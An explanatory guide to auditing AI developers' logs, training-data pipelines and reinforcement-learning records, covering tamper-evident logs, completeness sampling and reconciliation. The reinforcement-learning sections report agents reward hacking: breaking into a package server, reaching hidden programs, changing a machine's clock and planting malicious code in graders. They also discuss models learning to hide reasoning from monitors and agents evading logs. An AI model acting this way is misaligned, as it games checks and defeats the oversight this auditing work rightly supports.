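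The agent can write anything from 14:00 onwards. It may also be able to delete the last few entries, so that the machine seems to have stopped earlier. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting this after a takeover requires a copy of the log on another machine.

Forward integrity is much weaker against the company itself, whose staff set up the machine and could have kept the first key. Crosby and Wallach similarly object that the older approach trusts the logging machine until something goes wrong, whereas they assume its operator may be dishonest from the start. A careful auditor would want a changing key to protect against intruders and AI agents, and frequent outside roots to protect against the company.

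### Designs for AI records

Several researchers adapted these methods to AI records in 2026. Most of the results are small prototypes, and none of the papers reports a test on a large AI developer's logs. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), the most useful of these papers for an auditor, measures how long it takes to save an entry securely.

| Design | What exists | What the tests measured | What the paper does not claim |
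|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues, January | Python library that chains training events, deployment events and staff approvals | No performance figures | To be a full governance system, or to show what caused an event |
| Kao, February | Library that produces signed records of fixed size | 28 microseconds per record on one processor core | To solve key management, or to protect old records after key theft |
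| Nakrani, July | Python library that chains a conclusion to the documents behind it | 22 microseconds per entry in a log of 10,000; detection of all 2,000 test changes | That entries are true, or that the chain survives a full rewrite |
| Beshane, August | Program that signs a receipt for each decision by a policy filter | 27,193 requests per second, or about 242 if each entry reaches the disk first | That the model ran as recorded, or that the key's owner cannot keep two logs |
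| Bindschaedler and colleagues, September | Python recorder of about 1,500 lines for agents' tool calls | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | That every event reaches the recorder, or that entries are true after a takeover |

Hashing and signing add microseconds to operations that often take a second or more, so a developer can't plausibly object that a chain would slow down its agents. The detection rates mainly show that the code works, because detection follows from the mathematics. Nakrani edited, deleted, inserted and reordered entries, but did not test rebuilding the chain, which the design would not catch. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A bare chain missed changes to the last event, and no configuration detected a second version of the log until the researchers added outside roots.

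The test data were mostly artificial. Bindschaedler and colleagues used five real coding runs, with 38 events in total, and only to measure speed. Kao's largest test used a million synthetic events, whereas in 2009 Crosby and Wallach had run their tree on 80 million events from a system log. The mathematics doesn't depend on scale, but no one has yet tested how well a developer's staff would look after the keys or handle thousands of agents writing at once. Kao works for a company with patent applications on parts of the design.

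Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also deliberately omits the model's reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between model versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be text that the model's provider forbids customers to log. An evaluator who reads an agent's transcript to learn why it deleted a folder would need a separate commitment to the reasoning.

### Before an entry reaches the log

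Software usually writes an entry to temporary memory first and to disk a moment later. If the machine crashes in between, the agent's action has happened but its record is gone. No chain or tree will show the loss, because the entry was never added to one.

If the logging program answers requests before the disk has confirmed each entry, a crash can erase entries still in memory. Beshane measured how much the program slows down when it waits for the disk. With four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro, it handled 27,193 requests per second without waiting and about 242 with waiting, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. More workers did not help, because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. A user would hardly notice a 16-millisecond delay, but a service with 1,000 requests per second would need five such logs running in parallel. The faster version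 could lose about 27,000 entries if it crashed with one second of them still in memory.

Each signed receipt from Beshane's program shows whether the entry had reached the disk. The customer keeps the receipt and can later demand the matching entry and an inclusion proof. An auditor could collect receipts from several customers and demand the same for each. In the paper, Beshane also withdraws an earlier article's performance claims, which the released software had not reproduced, so auditors would be wise to rerun a vendor's benchmarks before relying on them.

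If an agent's action bypasses the logging software, there may be no receipt either, and the auditor has to look for missing events in other ways. Hardware that attests which software is running could make this harder to do. Entries that were false from the start still pass every check. But early commitments make lying riskier, because the company has to commit to an account before it knows what the auditor will ask or which other records will turn up. An honest company that finds its clock ran an hour slow can add a correction as a new entry and leave the old times in place.

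### The auditor's checks

The auditor should start by establishing when an outsider first received a root. If the company added March's log to a tree it built on 1 September, the root reflects the log as it stood in September, and anyone with access could have edited the log in the five months before that. The date should come from the outsider's own records, because the company can put any date in its files.

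The auditor then compares the roots with the promised schedule. A company that sends one every hour should have sent 720 in June. If the witness has only 717 and the three missing ones were due in a row, four hours passed between two roots, and someone could have changed entries written during that gap until the second root was sent. An outage may explain the gap, but a company can also delay a root on purpose while it alters a log, so the auditor should check what the agents were doing in those hours.

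An administrator who can edit the log and also holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The auditor should therefore ask who has had access to the key and, in a system with forward integrity, who could have copied the first key. The auditor must also get the key for checking signatures from an independent source, because a forger who replaces the log can also replace a key stored beside it.

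The auditor also needs the entries. If the company loses them, the root shows only that a log existed. Some deletions are legitimate, such as when a retention period ends. The company can then erase an entry's text and keep its hash, so that the rest of the tree still works. However, a hash can reveal a very short text. If an entry is only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents such guesses, provided the company erases the number along with the text.

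Finally, the auditor recomputes the roots from the raw log, using the same encoding as the company's software. Otherwise a different order of fields, or "1.0" in place of "1", will look like tampering. If an old root doesn't match, the auditor can test the middle root, discard half of the period, and repeat, because every root from before the first altered entry will still match and every later one will fail. With 720 hourly roots, ten tests are enough to find the hour in which the first altered entry was logged.

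## Testing whether records are missing

Checking hashes or reading the log more closely cannot reveal events that were never logged. Suppose an auditor samples 100 of the 960 deletions that the query found in the earlier example and confirms each one with the storage service. That is good evidence that the entries are accurate, but the result would be the same whether the log was missing 40 other deletions or 4,000.

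An auditor can test accuracy by starting from an entry and looking for the event it records, but testing completeness requires starting from an event and looking for its entry. The auditor therefore needs a way to learn about events without relying on the log. Financial auditors make the same distinction. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, treats existence and completeness as separate claims by a company's management. Under the standard, a test's relevance depends partly on whether the auditor designed it to find overstatement or understatement.

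### Gaps in numbering and time

The easiest test needs only the log. Many programs number their log entries consecutively. If a log runs from 1 to 10,000 but holds 9,990 entries, ten are missing, and the entries on either side of each gap show roughly when the missing ones were made.

Whether an entry lost on its way to the database leaves a gap depends on which program assigns the numbers. If the capture program numbers each command before sending the entry on, the loss leaves a gap. If the database assigns numbers on arrival, it numbers the surviving entries without a break. A command that bypasses the capture program gets no number in either case. Some databases also skip numbers harmlessly when they abandon a half-finished write, so the auditor should check the database's error log before suspecting a deletion. As with a hash chain, the auditor needs outside confirmation of the final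 number.

A long gap between entries can also be evidence that records are missing. Suppose a company's agents generate two entries a minute on average, at random moments. The chance that a given ten minutes pass without an entry is e^−20, or about one in 500 million. Real agents work in bursts and do less when their users are asleep, so the auditor should compare a quiet Tuesday night with other Tuesday nights. Gaps are easier to detect if the capture program also writes an entry every minute, called a heartbeat, whether or not anything has happened. A full day then has 1,440 heartbeats, and a missing one shows that something failed in that minute.

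Records lost evenly over a month leave no gap in the timeline, and a plausible excuse can hide the loss. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) describes collecting 577,517 videos through TikTok's interface for researchers, when the quota allowed for over a million. TikTok's documentation attributes such shortfalls to deleted and private videos. That probably explains much of the difference, since users have had longer to delete older videos. The paper's only explanation for a separate gap in 2018 is a guess that there was an error inside TikTok's systems.

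### Comparing two systems

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. Suppose the agents' log and the storage service's log each list 1,000 deletions for April. Comparing the totals would reveal no discrepancy, but when the auditor matches the entries one by one, only 970 appear in both logs. The 30 that appear only in the agents' log may be commands that the storage service refused. The 30 that appear only in the storage log may be deletions by human staff, or deletions by agents that the agents' log missed.

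Matching is easy if both systems record the same request number. Without one, the auditor has to match on times and file names, and clock errors and repeated attempts make this harder. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, lacked a shared identifier when they looked up Instagram posts, because Meta gives researchers different identifiers from those on its platforms. They had to combine automated searches with manual checks. They could look up TikTok videos directly because TikTok's research interface accepts the number in a video's web address. An auditor who expects to reconcile two systems should ask the company to put a shared number in both before the audit period begins.

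The two systems must also receive their information separately. If the capture program feeds both logs, both will lack the commands it missed, so they will still match. The auditor should trace both logs back to the point where they stop sharing a source, because a comparison can only reveal losses that happen after that point. A customer's or cloud provider's log usually separates from the developer's much earlier than a second database in the same company does. Auditors can also reconcile totals, such as the computing used by recorded training runs against overall computing use.

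### Tracing outside events into the log

Often there is no second log, but the auditor can still collect evidence of individual events from outside the company. Customers keep receipts and copies of conversations, and website operators record visits by AI agents. For each event, the auditor looks for the matching entry in the company's records.

Let f be the share of all events that the log lacks. An event chosen at random is in the log with probability 1 − f, so n events chosen independently are all in it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore

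1 − (1 − f)^n

METR traced 100 messages in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI's records. If 1% of events are missing from the records, a random sample of 100 events has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one missing event. A 95% chance requires tracing 299 events.

| Share of events missing | Events to trace for a 95% chance of catching one | Events to trace for a 99% chance | Entries missing if a million events took place |
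|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 |

Even if the auditor traces a sample of n events to the log and finds an entry for each, the log may lack entries for other events. The highest omission rate f compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −2.996, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so f is about 3/n. After 600 successful traces, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the log lacks no more than about 0.5% of events. For ten million events, that still allows about 50,000 missing entries, which could include the only important one.

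These figures assume the auditor picked the events independently and at random. Suppose instead the auditor traces 300 tool calls, 100 from each of three agent runs. If the software loses whole runs at a time, the 300 calls count as only three independent observations, and a log that lacked half the runs would still pass one time in eight. In that case the auditor should sample runs rather than calls.

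Complaints and known incidents are worth tracing because a company that hides events will hide the embarrassing ones. If a company has removed 20 of its 100 incidents from a log of a million events, 3,000 random traces have only about a 6% chance of finding a missing incident. Tracing ten incidents that became known outside the company has about a 90% chance, provided the company didn't know which ten. A careful company would leave those ten in the log, so the most useful incidents are ones the company doesn't realise an outsider knows about. Complaints and known incidents are not random samples, and under the PCAOB standard an auditor cannot project results from items chosen for a particular characteristic to the whole population. The auditor should therefore report this sample separately from the random one.

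### Estimating how many are missing

When some of the traced events are missing from the records, the auditor can use capture-recapture to estimate how many events there were in all. The method comes from biologists who marked animals, released them and counted how many marked ones they caught the next time.

Suppose the log contains 9,000 events. The auditor has learned independently of 1,000 events, and 900 of these are in the log. The log seems to catch about 90% of events, so the 9,000 entries should be about 90% of the total:

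total ≈ 9,000 × 1,000 / 900 = 10,000

About 1,000 events are therefore missing from the log. The auditor has seen 100 of them, and nobody has a record of the other 900 or so. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, a medical study that used this method to count infections, uses a slightly adjusted formula. Here, that formula gives an estimated total of 9,999 events, with a 95% range of roughly 9,800 to 10,200.

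The study lists four conditions for using the method. Both sources must cover the same defined population, so the auditor can't compare a log of deletions with a customer's list of all file changes. The auditor must be able to match records reliably between the two sources. The sources must not depend on each other, and every event must have the same chance of getting into each source.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail in a company's computer systems. Suppose 12,000 events occurred, but a network fault kept 2,000 of them out of both the log and the auditor's source. The counts would still be 9,000 in the log, 1,000 in the auditor's source and 900 in both. The auditor would again estimate 10,000 events and report that the log is 90% complete, when it is only 75% complete. The 95% range would not reveal the error, because it covers only random sampling error.

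The error usually makes the log look more complete than it is, because the same things tend to make an event hard for both sources to record. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how completely doctors in Wallonia reported the illness in 2012, may have overestimated completeness in this way. The microbiologists who supplied its second list also had a duty to report cases, so a case on one list was more likely to be on the other. The opposite error can occur if the second source mostly records commands that bypass the capture program, because the overlap will then be small and the estimated total number of events too high.

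A third source can help reveal such dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But a third log doesn't help if all three lose their entries in the same network fault. A safer design makes one source a random sample of the whole population, drawn without regard to the other source. The other source can then be used however unrepresentative it is, according to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), which applies the idea to disease testing, advises drawing the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that the sampling doesn't affect who volunteers.

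Epidemiologists can draw such a sample from a list of residents. An auditor has no list of all the events but can sample minutes instead. If someone independent has kept the network traffic, the auditor can pick 200 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month at random and look for every event in them. The auditor should pick the minutes only after the company has handed over the root for the month. Otherwise the company could repair just the entries that the auditor is going to check.

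### Planting test events

An auditor can also seed events by opening ordinary customer accounts, giving the company's agents tasks, and writing down the time and result of each one. Once the company hands over the log, the auditor checks whether it contains these events. The arithmetic is the same as for tracing, so if all of 299 seeded events appear, the upper bound on the omission rate is about 1%. This bound applies only to events like the seeded ones.

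The seeded events have to vary, because 300 short requests from one office on a Monday morning provide little evidence about whether the log captures long commands, peak traffic or activity in a data centre on another continent. Some tasks should crash halfway, and some should lead the agent to use a general command-line tool. An auditor who wants a 1% bound for each of five routes into the log needs 299 events per route, or 1,495 altogether.

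The company must not be able to recognise the seeded events, or it can take special care to record them. Payment details, network addresses and oddly formal prompts can all reveal the auditor. The request for records can too, so it should cover all customers in the period, not just the auditor's accounts. If privacy concerns prevent the company from handing over that much, it can first commit to the whole log and then produce the entries that the auditor names. The auditor should also commit to the list of seeded events by giving a third party its hash before the test begins, so that the company can't claim that the auditor invented the missing events afterwards.

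Some seeded events must look like incidents, because routine requests won't show whether a company removes embarrassing entries. For example, the auditor could tell an agent to leave a folder in the auditor's own storage alone, then assign it a task that gives it a reason to delete the folder. Such tests may break the company's terms of use, so the contract should permit them without specifying when they will happen.

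An auditor who checks too early will also mistake delayed records for missing ones. According to TikTok's documentation, a new video can take up to 48 hours to appear in the company's research interface, but Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, found high failure rates for up to 72 hours.

Seeding works less well for training, because outsiders can't start a training run on the developer's machines. An auditor on site could ask engineers in several teams to start ten short runs, and could then check whether all ten appear in the company's list of training runs. Because staff would know about the test, it could expose a faulty list but probably not a run that managers want to hide.

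### Gaps that outsiders found in platform data

Social media companies have supplied data to outside researchers for years, and researchers have used versions of these tests to find large gaps in it.

In February 2020, Facebook gave academics in a consortium called Social Science One a dataset on how people interacted with web links. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The missing users had shown no detectable political leaning. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the discrepancy by reconciling the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Facebook blamed a technical error and said it had told the affected partners. Slashdot's *Facebook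 Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a report in which Gary King, a co-chair of the consortium, said that dozens of papers had already relied on the data.

An earlier comparison had produced a smaller mismatch. In an addendum to their earlier research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) explain that fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's original dataset but 7% in independent panel data from Nielsen, restricted to the same kinds of links. The difference could have been due to how the two sources covered phones and desktop computers. But when Facebook supplied corrected data, its figure also fell to 7%. The three-point difference had come from leaving some hundred million people out of the data, which is a good reason to insist on explaining every difference, even one that has a plausible explanation. The omission had also made Facebook look worse than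 it was, which is much more consistent with a fault than with a cover-up.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues traced events into TikTok's research interface, starting with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated. The interface initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. Some were missing because the researchers had requested videos in batches of 100, and a deleted video in a batch could stop the interface from returning others that were still public. By making smaller requests and trying again, they recovered about 18% of the missing videos. Another 36% were deleted or private. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of the original 260,000, were public but unavailable through the interface.

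Some of these videos came from Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes, and almost 10,000 were advertisements. The researchers found no explanation for 21% of the 70,239. They sent TikTok examples and an advance copy of the report. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had given no public explanation by the time they published. The researchers also began checking ten of the unavailable videos every day. Most stayed unavailable for a month, so a brief outage is an unlikely cause.

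Bekavac and Mayer recorded over 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two accounts they controlled around the German election of 2025 and the US election of 2024. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts in the platforms' research interfaces. Both accounts followed mostly political material, so the percentages may not hold for the platforms as a whole.

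Much of the Instagram gap comes from Meta's rule about which accounts to include. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then 100, which would exclude 11% and 2% of the same posts. A narrow definition of "incident" would shrink an AI company's incident log in the same way. On TikTok, 54% of the political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others, so the losses fell more heavily on the material that someone studying elections would need.

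Archives of political advertising raise a similar problem. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), a study of political advertisements in Brazil, found that entries in Facebook's archive appeared and disappeared from day to day, so it could not establish how many it had missed. An auditor can at least detect such changes by running the same query twice, a week apart.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disagreed (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*). The findings on TikTok's data access were still preliminary in February 2026, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

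### What financial auditors must check

Financial auditors depend on reports that their clients generate, such as a list of unpaid invoices. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses such a report as evidence must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the client's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the report is precise and detailed enough for the audit. Asking employees does not provide enough evidence on its own.

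Newer rules cover information that a company received from someone else and passes on electronically to its auditor, such as a bank statement. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls that should prevent changes work. This requirement applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

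Auditors do not always follow the rules. *PCAOB Wants Greater Auditor Scrutiny of Company-Produced Information* (2024) reports that 17% of the deficiencies inspectors identified in 2021 and 2022 involved too little testing of company-produced or other data, or of the controls over it.

Most of these requirements would suit AI logs, although AS 1105 doesn't apply to them. Before sampling from an export of agent transcripts, an auditor should test the export by reading the query that produced it, rerunning that query and reconciling the result with the raw store. If a developer passes on a cloud provider's usage log, the auditor should find out whether and how the developer changed it or, better, get a copy directly from the provider. The standard also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above indirect evidence.

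Testing controls instead of data requires more caution at an AI developer than in a financial audit. A financial auditor might confirm that only two employees can edit the invoice list and then rely on the list. An AI developer's auditor would also have to establish what every agent with access to the company's code could change, and permissions that seem safe may not stop an agent that can rewrite the capture program. Testing controls can reduce the number of events to trace, but an auditor who suspects the agents should still trace some.

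Financial auditors can usually check a company's sales records against those of its customers and banks, which have their own reasons to keep accurate records. AI auditors often have no such outside records to check. For example, an agent that edits a file inside its developer's network may leave no record with anyone else. Financial auditors can also ignore small errors, because a ten-dollar invoice won't change anyone's view of a large company. But a single missing transcript might be the one in which an agent switched off its monitoring, so AI auditors can't treat a low omission rate as harmless without knowing what kind of entries are missing.

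## Auditing the training data pipeline

A developer might describe its training data as public web pages with the personal information removed. To test that description, an auditor has to trace the data through every program that handled them, from the original web pages to the batches used to update the model's weights. This is harder than reconciling two deletion logs, because training data are supposed to shrink and change along the way. A filter that receives five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes on four trillion may be working correctly.

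### From the source to the trainer

The auditor first maps the data's lineage, the path from each source to the model. Typically, the developer's programs collect web pages and licensed text, remove duplicates, discard documents that fail a filter, and split the rest into tokens. A data loader then mixes the sources and passes batches to the trainer, the program that adjusts the model's weights. For each step, the auditor records who is responsible, which version of the code ran, and which files went in and came out.

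Engineers may draw the pipeline as they designed it and forget a script that a colleague ran once to add a late dataset. The company's job scheduler, which starts programs on its machines, should have a record of that script. The auditor can search the scheduler's history for every job that wrote to a folder that the data loader later read from.

Code changes often, so a filter's current version is poor evidence of what the filter did last year. The auditor needs the version that ran and its settings, since changing a threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 can determine whether billions of documents stay in the dataset. The auditor also needs a manifest of the files before and after each step. The files that leave one step should have the same hashes as the files that enter the next. If the filter received a file that the duplicate remover never produced, someone added it between those two steps.

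The auditor can re-run the filter on a random sample of 10,000 documents from its input and compare the results with the recorded decisions. If all 10,000 match, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of the recorded decisions are wrong. Some filters use a small neural network whose scores vary slightly between chips, so the re-run may give different decisions for a few documents near the threshold. This variation does not explain mismatches far from the threshold.

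The auditor needs the rejected documents for this test. At about four bytes per token, 3.4 trillion tokens of rejected text take up roughly 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, so storage cost is a weak reason to delete them. Privacy law may be a stronger reason. If the developer has to delete the documents, it can keep each one's hash and score, but the auditor then can't re-run the filter on them.

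A random sample of 10,000 documents will usually miss rare material, such as instructions for making a pathogen that appear in one document in 100,000. The auditor can instead search the filter's input with a broad list of keywords and sample from the results, or plant marked test documents in the input and check which ones reach the manifest.

A filter can also run exactly as recorded and still miss what it was meant to remove. One that recognises only American phone numbers, for example, will leave Indian ones in the data. Someone therefore has to read documents, preferably in the form the trainer received them. If two readers find private details in six of 300 documents chosen at random from the manifest, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. For a manifest of 10.5 billion documents, even the low end of that range means more than 70 million documents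 with private details. The readers should also sample what the filter rejected, in case it removed harmless text in a particular dialect. If a developer refuses to let outsiders read its data, cryptographic attestation may establish some narrower properties of the dataset.

### Reconciling the counts

Suppose a developer collected 20.0 trillion tokens. Its records show that it removed 6.1 trillion as duplicates and filtered out another 3.4 trillion, which leaves

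20.0 − 6.1 − 3.4 = 10.5

The manifest also lists 10.5 trillion tokens, so the records agree up to this point. But according to the training log, the trainer consumed 11.2 trillion. The auditor has to explain the extra 0.7 trillion.

| Possible explanation | Innocent or troubling | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer read some documents more than once | Innocent | The same documents in several batches |
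| The run crashed and repeated steps from the last checkpoint | Innocent | Step numbers that jump backwards |
| Two programs count tokens differently | Innocent | Different totals for the same file |
| Staff added an approved dataset late in the run | Innocent, if they documented it at the time | A second manifest from before the addition |
| The loader read a folder of rejected documents | Troubling | Hashes that match the filter's rejects |
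| Someone added an undisclosed source | Troubling | Hashes that match nothing in the pipeline's records |
| Someone shortened the manifest after the run | Troubling | A manifest that doesn't match its earlier commitment |

Arithmetic can eliminate some of these explanations. If a batch holds 16 million tokens, a gap of 0.7 trillion tokens is 43,750 steps. A developer that saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps loses 500 steps in an average crash, so it would take about 88 crashes to explain the whole gap. If the log records 20 crashes, they account for about 0.16 trillion tokens, and the auditor still has to explain the rest.

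To separate the innocent explanations from the troubling ones, the auditor matches every document in the trainer's batches against the manifest. This divides the 11.2 trillion tokens into first readings of listed documents, repeat readings of those documents, and unlisted documents. Repeats, crashes and differences in counting don't introduce unlisted documents. Suppose the three totals are 10.3, 0.8 and 0.1 trillion. The repeats are more than large enough to explain the gap, but 0.1 trillion tokens came from outside the manifest, and 0.2 trillion tokens in the manifest never reached the trainer. As with the two deletion logs, equal totals can hide such differences, so the auditor should run this test even when the counts agree.

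A sample is enough to detect a large addition. If the whole gap consists of unlisted documents, they make up 6.25% of what the trainer consumed, and a random sample of 50 equally long passages has a 96% chance of including at least one. Small additions are much harder to find. A benchmark's questions and answers might total ten million tokens, or about one in every million tokens, so the auditor has to search the batches for those questions directly. The auditor should insist on exact counts, because rounding a single figure to the nearest 0.1 trillion can hide up to 50 billion tokens, enough for 500,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

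Auditing the data pipeline depends on a log of which documents went into each batch. The auditor should hash the text of the sampled passages, because a developer could give an undisclosed document the name of a listed one. If no such log exists, the auditor can sometimes reconstruct the batches from the loader's code, the manifest and the random seed. The reconstruction shows what the trainer should have read, and the auditor can repeat some of the training steps to test whether it did.

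### Auditing reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so no manifest can list that data in advance. The auditor can instead check the environments (the files, tools and network permissions available to the model for each task), the graders, and the records of attempts and rewards.

For each environment, the auditor should find out whether the model can complete the task with the tools provided and whether it can reach the answer some other way. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a training task from May that was unintentionally impossible because it required files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break into the server that supplied its software packages.

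Auditors can find candidates for such faults by listing the tasks that no attempt has solved, though some of these will just be hard. Unsolved tasks are also a good place to look for misconduct. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were among those 198. A sudden jump in a task's success rate is also suspicious, because the model may have found a shortcut.

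The auditor has to read the exact input that each grader received. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers who monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour have a reason to keep it from the graders, since a model that loses reward for something in its reasoning may learn to stop writing it there. The auditor can't confirm from the grader's instructions alone that the reasoning was kept out, because the code that assembles the input can include it by mistake.

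Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two checks. An auditor can read 100 random grader inputs and look for reasoning in them. The auditor can also take recorded attempts, change only the reasoning, and see whether the scores change. Some graders give different scores to the same attempt, so the auditor should first score unchanged attempts several times to measure that variation.

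The auditor should reconcile the reward records separately. Suppose the model made 1,000,000 attempts, the grader scored 960,000 and the trainer used 900,000. The 40,000 unscored attempts may have run out of time. The trainer may have skipped the other 60,000 because all attempts at the same task got the same score, and many training methods learn nothing from identical scores. But someone could have dropped attempts from the records because they looked bad, so the auditor should check that the 40,000 reached the time limit. The auditor should then read some of the highest-scoring attempts from start to finish, because a model can get the same score by copying the answer as by working it out, and only the steps it took show which it did.

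### Errors that developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed errors of this kind. The figures for graders that saw reasoning come from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It discussed Anthropic's disclosures in the post above and OpenAI's in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

| Models | Error | How the developer found it | Data affected | Outside confirmation |
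|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Training exposed reasoning to graders, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about preventing it | Redwood Research gives no method | Redwood Research gives no figure | METR helped Anthropic clarify what had happened |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical fault exposed reasoning, mostly near the end of training | Anthropic noticed it; Redwood Research gives no method | Under 0.01% of samples | Redwood Research describes none |
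| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical fault exposed reasoning | It went unnoticed for a long time; Redwood Research gives no method | About 8% of training episodes | Redwood Research discussed the disclosure but describes no check of the data |
| OpenAI models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant | Some graders saw reasoning | An automatic scan of past training runs | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Redwood Research reviewed a draft and questioned staff |
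| OpenAI's internal research model in the Hugging Face incident | Training rewarded unintended methods | A review of reasoning, actions and outputs from past runs | OpenAI charts rates for part of a run but gives no total | None for the training findings |

The suggested sample of 100 grader inputs would almost certainly have caught the fault that affected 8% of episodes, but had less than a 1% chance of catching the one that affected under 0.01%. Such a fault usually affects every attempt in a faulty environment, so an auditor would do better to read one or two inputs from each environment. A reader's comment under Redwood Research's post quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, according to which the larger fault affected only computer use, office tasks and a few science environments. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible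 for checking all of them.

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and noted that the models were quite willing to describe their intended misbehaviour. OpenAI's scan later found that it had made the same error. A model's candour is evidence about how training affected it, but only weak evidence about which data a grader received.

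OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is that the model may have learned to leave out things it rarely said. If it mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150 because of a misplaced decimal), too few to move an average but possibly enough for the model to stop mentioning it.

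The reviewer also wrote that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI had withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive and dismissed one scenario without sharing its reasons. The review therefore gives some support to OpenAI's reasoning but doesn't independently confirm the 1.5%.

OpenAI's August finding is more serious because training rewarded the misconduct itself. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the hidden program, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post an exact update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

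According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and in one run models also probed infrastructure more often. Models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. OpenAI argues that cheating is hard to define, because developers sometimes want a clever shortcut. Some models also tried to deceive the automatic graders, for example by inserting malicious code into the grader's environment. Auditors should therefore run the grader on a machine that the model can't reach.

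OpenAI had little to gain from inventing this finding, so training probably did reward these methods. The rates are less certain because OpenAI chose which run and which part of it to chart, decided what counted as cheating, and searched mainly through the models' written reasoning, which would miss any cheating a model didn't write about.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported the finding from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says it hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but doesn't specify which ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation covering 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier training episodes, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points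 out.

### What the finished model can reveal

An auditor who can't see the training data can still look for traces of it in the model. The simplest test is to give the model the beginning of a document and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Suppose an invoice contains a random ten-digit number. A model that had never seen the invoice would have one chance in ten billion of guessing the number, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that some copy of the invoice was in the training data. A correct continuation of a famous speech is much weaker evidence about any particular source, because thousands of websites quote the speech.

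The prompt can affect whether a model reproduces an article. OpenAI has accused The New York Times, which is suing it over copyright, of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to reproduce articles. An auditor can reduce this problem by using short prompts and running the same test on comparable articles that the model can't have seen. The auditor must also turn off web search, or the model may fetch the article while it answers.

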